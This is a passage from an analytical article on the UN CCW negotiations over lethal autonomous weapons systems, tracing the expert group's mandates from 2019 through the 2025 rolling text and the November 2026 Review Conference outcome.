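|---|---|---|
| Separating fully from partially autonomous weapons | Level of autonomy is not a workable dividing line | Several, unnamed |
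| "Human control" as the agreed term | Opposed as consensus language | Canada, Israel, United States |
| Risk of bias in targeting algorithms | Premature | Russia, United States |
| Ethical concerns | Autonomy may sometimes improve ethical standards | United States |
| Guidance on weapons reviews | Too prescriptive, since reviews are a national matter | India |
| "Human responsibility" | Not a legal term | Austria, Cuba |

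Austria and Cuba both wanted a treaty, so not every objection came from states that opposed one.

For the December session, Pecsteen proposed that the Review Conference put the agreed substance into a political declaration and give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". India, Turkey and the United States considered the declaration too far-reaching and wanted it to stick to language the group had already agreed, such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that a declaration which only repeated the principles would ignore several years of progress. Some states wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, while the United States feared that the word "instrument" would prejudge the outcome. Russia wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

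The dispute ended on 8 December, when the draft lost nearly all its substance. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) says that the draft had contained the two-part structure and a mandate to "negotiate an instrument", and that both disappeared on the last day. Only a few paragraphs remained. One recorded that the group had considered how to reflect its deliberations, including possible conclusions and recommendations, but had not reached consensus. The sections meant for the declaration became a chairperson's summary, annexed to the report. The summary covered IHL, state responsibility, human accountability, human–machine interaction and ways to reduce risk.

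This change of status helps to explain the failure, because the delegations could let the text stand as Pecsteen's account of the discussion but would not adopt it as their own conclusions.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stop Killer Robots blames a small group including India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Human Rights Watch's *General Statement Convention Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference* (2021) names Israel instead of the United Kingdom. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle. A later SIPRI chapter gives most weight to India and Cuba, which objected to most of the draft. It reports that Pecsteen had no choice but to issue the draft under his sole responsibility. These accounts are compatible, since several states can block the same text for different reasons. Cuba's support for a treaty suggests that its reasons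 differed from Russia's.

### The Sixth Review Conference

The group had made no recommendation on its future when the Review Conference opened on 13 December. Many states wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, and most wanted the group to meet for fifteen or twenty days in 2022. By 16 December, closed-door talks had produced a text with no mandate to negotiate. Acheson (2021), in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, called it a "compromise" text, putting the word in quotation marks. The conference adopted a similar mandate the next day and gave the group ten days.

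The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces the decision, under which the group was to continue its work "to strengthen the Convention". It was to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with the convention's existing protocols as an example to take into account. Its task also covered "other options related to the normative and operational framework" for LAWS. The group was to build on its earlier recommendations and conclusions, "bringing in expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects". International law, in particular the UN Charter and IHL, and "relevant ethical perspectives" were to guide it.

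The new text still left the framework undefined, but dropped "clarification, consideration and development". It was stronger in one respect, because to "elaborate" measures suggests drafting them, whereas the 2019 mandate had asked only for recommendations. The mention of protocols also helped supporters of a treaty, but the text cited them only as an example to take into account and also allowed "other options". It restored the word "possible", which was missing from the 2019 sentence on the framework. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "ambiguous", and Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that experts thought it did not provide for substantive work on a binding measure.

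### Why the 2019 mandate was not fulfilled

The group made none of the substantive recommendations that the 2019 mandate had asked for. The December report did not even recommend more talks, which might have counted as one. Diplomats agreed on the new mandate only afterwards, in informal consultations.

Lost time is the weakest explanation. The pandemic delayed serious drafting until August 2021, but the group still had more than the minimum number of days, and Bruun found that most states' views on the policy options did not change during the year. Russia may also have used the dispute over meeting formats to slow the talks, as Bruun suggests. If so, the disagreement over policy caused some of the delay.

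The mandate's vague wording did more harm, because governments could present very different proposals as fulfilling it and opponents of Pecsteen's draft could complain that he was exceeding it. In December he urged delegations to accept "constructive ambiguity" again. Ambiguity had worked in 2019, when delegations only needed to agree on a subject for discussion, but this time they had to agree on what to recommend about it.

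The main obstacle to agreed recommendations was disagreement among states over whether IHL already sufficed and whether any new commitment should be binding. Because decisions required consensus, even the points on which views had converged did not reach the Review Conference as agreed recommendations. With majority voting, supporters of a treaty could probably have obtained a negotiating mandate, although states that opposed the treaty could still have refused to join it.

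Sixteen states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and South Africa, protested in a joint statement that states should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". This complaint has more force against states that would not let the group record common ground, since a government that sincerely considers IHL sufficient does nothing improper by refusing to negotiate a treaty. After the conference, Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to consider another forum. One possibility was the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start treaty negotiations over the objections of a few states.

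## Later mandates and the Review Conference of November 2026

After the Sixth Review Conference, states rewrote the group's mandate in 2022, 2023 and 2026. The phrase "normative and operational framework" stayed in the mandate until at least 2023, but by then it no longer described the group's main subject.

### The mandates compared

| Year | Operative verb | Object | Report due | "Normative and operational framework" |
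|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "explore and agree on" | "possible recommendations on options" | 2017 annual meeting | Absent |
| 2019 | Make recommendations on "clarification, consideration and development" | "aspects of" the framework | 2020 annual meeting and 2021 Review Conference | Present, as the main subject |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate" | "possible measures" | 2022 annual meeting | Present, under "other options" |
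| 2022 | "intensify the consideration of proposals and elaborate" | "possible measures" | 2023 annual meeting | Present, under "other options" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate" | "a set of elements of an instrument" and other possible measures | 2026 Review Conference | Present, under "other options" |
| 2026 | "elaborate" | An instrument of undecided legal nature | 2028 | Not in the wording that press reports quote |

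Under the 2019 mandate, the group's recommendations had to be about the framework. From 2021 the framework appeared only in a catch-all category, "other options related to" the framework, listed after the example of the existing protocols. States never agreed what the framework was. Instead they gave the group more definite things to produce, first measures and then the elements of an instrument.

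### The reports of 2022 and 2023

Flávio Damico of Brazil chaired the group in both years. Its 2022 report added little to the guiding principles. It affirmed that a state bears international responsibility for any wrongful act involving LAWS, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL.

The May 2023 report had more substance. The group agreed that states must not use LAWS that are incapable of being used in accordance with IHL, and that "control" over these weapons is needed to uphold the law. It left out the word "human" to avoid the disputed term "human control". It also agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. Many governments had suggested such limits in their 2020 commentaries, but the group had not adopted them as conclusions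 before. The words "when necessary" let each state judge when the limits applied.

That November the annual meeting gave the group a new task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (as restated in the report of a later annual meeting, United Nations 2025). The "elements" were parts such as a definition or a prohibition, and the "instrument" could be a protocol, a political declaration or something else. States that disagreed about a treaty could therefore draft together, a compromise much like the one Germany had proposed in 2018 with its "Outcome Document".

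The mandate also gave the group more time. It ran until the 2026 Review Conference, although states asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, pointed out in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the group had never had a three-year mandate before.

### The draft of December 2025

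In den Bosch introduced a "rolling text" during the second session of 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has five parts and is about four pages long.

It begins with what the group called a "characterisation", a term that commits states to less than "definition". Under it, a lethal autonomous weapon system is an integrated combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if it destroys objects without killing anyone. But it must perform all three functions without intervention, so a weapon whose operator selects each target does not qualify.

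The draft prohibits the use of LAWS in all circumstances if they are any of the following: of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL. It also prohibits using LAWS to attack civilians. All of this is already unlawful with any weapon. The draft also prohibits LAWS whose effects in an attack users cannot foresee and limit as far as IHL requires in the situation. This is closer to the ICRC's 2021 proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, but because it refers to IHL, a government can regard it as existing law too. The ICRC and the Group of 13 had both wanted a ban on targeting people, but the draft does not include one.

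Another paragraph covered more than use, providing that States "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except for the minimum number needed for training and countermeasures.

On the human role, the draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. It then lists measures that states "should" take:

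- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
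- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Only one phrase, at the start of the characterisation, remained in square brackets. It limited the wording to "the scope of the application of the CCW" and to the group's own set of elements, which would have made it harder to apply the wording to policing, for example, or to use it in a treaty negotiated elsewhere. However, states agreed on less than the near-absence of brackets suggested. The group had accepted the paragraphs provisionally, on the understanding that nothing had consensus until everything did, and any state could reopen them.

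### What the draft took from the guiding principles

India later said the agreed elements built on the eleven principles and made them concrete. This fairly describes some of the December draft.

| 2019 principle | Treatment in the December 2025 draft | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) IHL applies fully | Repeated | IHL binds states, parties to conflict and individuals, not machines |
| (b) and (d) Responsibility and accountability | Repeated, partly word for word | Internal mechanisms to investigate incidents |
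| (c) Human–machine interaction | Replaced by "human judgement and control" | Limits on targets, time, area and engagements |
| (e) Weapons reviews | Repeated, as something states "should" do beyond their legal obligations | A further review after significant modifications |
| (f) Security and proliferation | Nothing on hacking or terrorism | A bar on transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully |
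| (g) Risk assessment and mitigation | Expanded | Realistic testing, and measures against biased data and excessive trust in machines |
| (h) to (j) Benefits for IHL, not treating machines as human, peaceful uses | No direct equivalent | None |

The largest change concerns principle (c). The draft replaced its general wording with specific limits, although as recommendations. The draft's characterisation had no counterpart in the principles. The draft also largely omitted the principles that mattered most to governments wary of regulation, and some of those governments tried to regain what they had lost in statements during the final session.

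### Pressure from New York

The CCW talks also faced competition from other efforts to regulate LAWS. In 2023 Guterres called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit LAWS that operate without human control and regulate the rest. He and the president of the ICRC issued a joint appeal that October, and the General Assembly took up the subject in December.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, setting up informal consultations in New York. A third resolution passed in committee in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the previous resolution, voted against it, as did Russia.

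These majorities show that most governments wanted faster progress, but they are weaker evidence that those governments were ready to leave the CCW. In the third resolution, 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the convention's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", but it did not open its own negotiations. A state could vote for this and still hope that any treaty would include Russia and the United States.

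Support for negotiations was also growing inside the CCW. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at over 70 by August 2026, including 66 CCW parties, or just over half the membership. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, however, Mei Ching Liu (2025) expected that the group might fail to agree on the outstanding issues, and that even if it succeeded, negotiations on a binding instrument might not start until after 2026.

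### The agreement of September 2026

When the group's last session began on 31 August, some supporters of regulation already feared that a text everyone could accept would contain too little. In March, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had reported that Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". The ICRC (2026) urged delegations not to weaken the characterisation and, in particular, to keep the ban on LAWS with unpredictable effects.

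On 3 September the chair circulated a revised report without the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. According to the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He therefore left the subject for possible future negotiations. The disagreement over verbs again raised the question of legal form, which the 2023 mandate had postponed.

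Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the deletion, though most of them still wanted to keep the draft. Norway compared the draft to a "razor-thin landing zone". Chile also regretted the absence of the requirement that systems be explainable. Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that recipients could divert the weapons to other users. India raised the same risk that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, and it is close to the concern in principle (f).

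The characterisation was still open on the last day. Before adoption, In den Bosch put an interpretation on the record, which is preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that the characterisation depended on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had not adopted proposals to base it on the system's intended purpose or primary function. If users chose a category of targets and the weapon found its own targets within it, their choice would not by itself exclude the weapon from the characterisation. A "specific group of targets", by contrast, meant a grouping that the people carrying out the attack had determined themselves, such as a particular formation.

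The distinction seems to exclude some attacks on a known formation from the characterisation. If so, it fits awkwardly with a test based on what a weapon can do, because a crew could fire the same anti-tank munition at a column it had identified or at an area where the munition might find any tank.

At the same meeting, Türkiye set limits on what it was accepting. It said that the elements created no new obligations, that "must" referred only to duties each state already had, and that references to control and human judgement did not require constant direct control. In its view, the work also should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The chair then asked delegations to "stop the clock" and return at half past seven, and the group adopted its report late that night.

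The adopted elements kept the division between prohibitions and regulations but contained less than the December draft. A week later, at the preparatory committee for the Review Conference, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. According to the transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), France listed several missing subjects: reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters, technical standards for testing, and the practical side of accountability. Panama said that ethical considerations and guidance on applying human control were missing. The December draft had covered all of these subjects at least briefly, except technical standards for testing.

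The United States was much more positive, and praised the characterisation and the paragraphs on "control and human judgment". That phrase was a compromise between the rival terms of the 2019 dispute, but its word order meant that "human" qualified only "judgment", the term Washington had always preferred. Russia also told the committee that human control was important for compliance with IHL, provided states chose its forms and methods themselves.

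The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on future work. It qualified the first recommendation with the phrase "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same reservation that had accompanied the guiding principles since 2018. The group nevertheless completed its mandate, unlike its 2021 predecessor, and Liu's doubts about the elements proved too pessimistic.

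### The Seventh Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama arrived with a proposal to start negotiations. They wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. They argued that the group had discussed the subject for long enough. Austria had argued in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes, and Panama had suggested that five meeting days would be plenty if states merely repeated the old mandate.

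The main positions differed on the form of an instrument as much as on its content:

- **Russia** saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions, believed LAWS could reduce the harm of war, and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.
- **The United States** wanted several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical issues and voluntary exchanges of national practice. At the conference it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.
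- **China** asked for a mandate acceptable to all. As the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains, it supports a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and would ban only systems without meaningful human involvement, while regulating others.
- **France** was open to negotiations and favoured a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts.
- **Germany** backed an "international instrument" in preference to a binding protocol.
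- **Switzerland** wanted a legally binding instrument but would accept a combination with political commitments.
- **The United Kingdom** stressed the need for broad support and for work to stay within the CCW.

The conference met from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Stanciuc (2026), drawing on Politico and NPR, recounts in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations throughout the week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegations worked on a text informally to get round the veto, but adopting it still required Russian consent.

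Russia was one of several obstacles to a treaty mandate. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States also resisted binding rules. The diplomats represented one side of the argument, but Türkiye's September statement confirms their account of its position. Japan and South Korea had been less explicit in public, mainly insisting on keeping the major military powers in the process.

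The Guardian counted more than 100 states in favour of new law, and a Swissinfo report excerpted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, put support for negotiations at nearly 100. Under the consensus rule, this support was not enough to decide the outcome. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland and others softened their position in the final hours because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.

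States reached the deal at about half past four in the morning. They are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law, and the group of experts will report in 2028. Politico found no mention of a legally binding instrument in the decision. The result could therefore be a protocol, voluntary rules or a mixture of the two, and any party can still block its adoption.

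### Achievement or delay

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement that year, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the proceedings, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument.

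The wording gives this view some support. Earlier mandates were for recommendations, measures or elements, and this one is for the instrument itself. Delegations also have an agreed set of elements to draw on, which they lacked in 2021. The two-year schedule is closer to the seven states' one year than to the United States' five years.

The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the result. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International accused states of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute objected that governments were content to keep talking while the weapons "enable atrocities". Brazil had joined the compromise, but its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

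The critics' point about the verb "elaborate" is well supported, since it had already appeared in the mandates of 2021 and 2022 and neither produced an instrument. Their concern about time is also more pressing than it was in 2019. Activists now say that drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

Some governments have looked for a way around the deadlock. In September, Panama pointed to Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, to call a conference to consider a new protocol. No single state could prevent the meeting, but the practice of consensus would still apply once it began. A General Assembly process would also avoid the practice of consensus, but India, South Korea and South Africa, which was itself calling for negotiations, all warned that month against splitting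 the work between forums.
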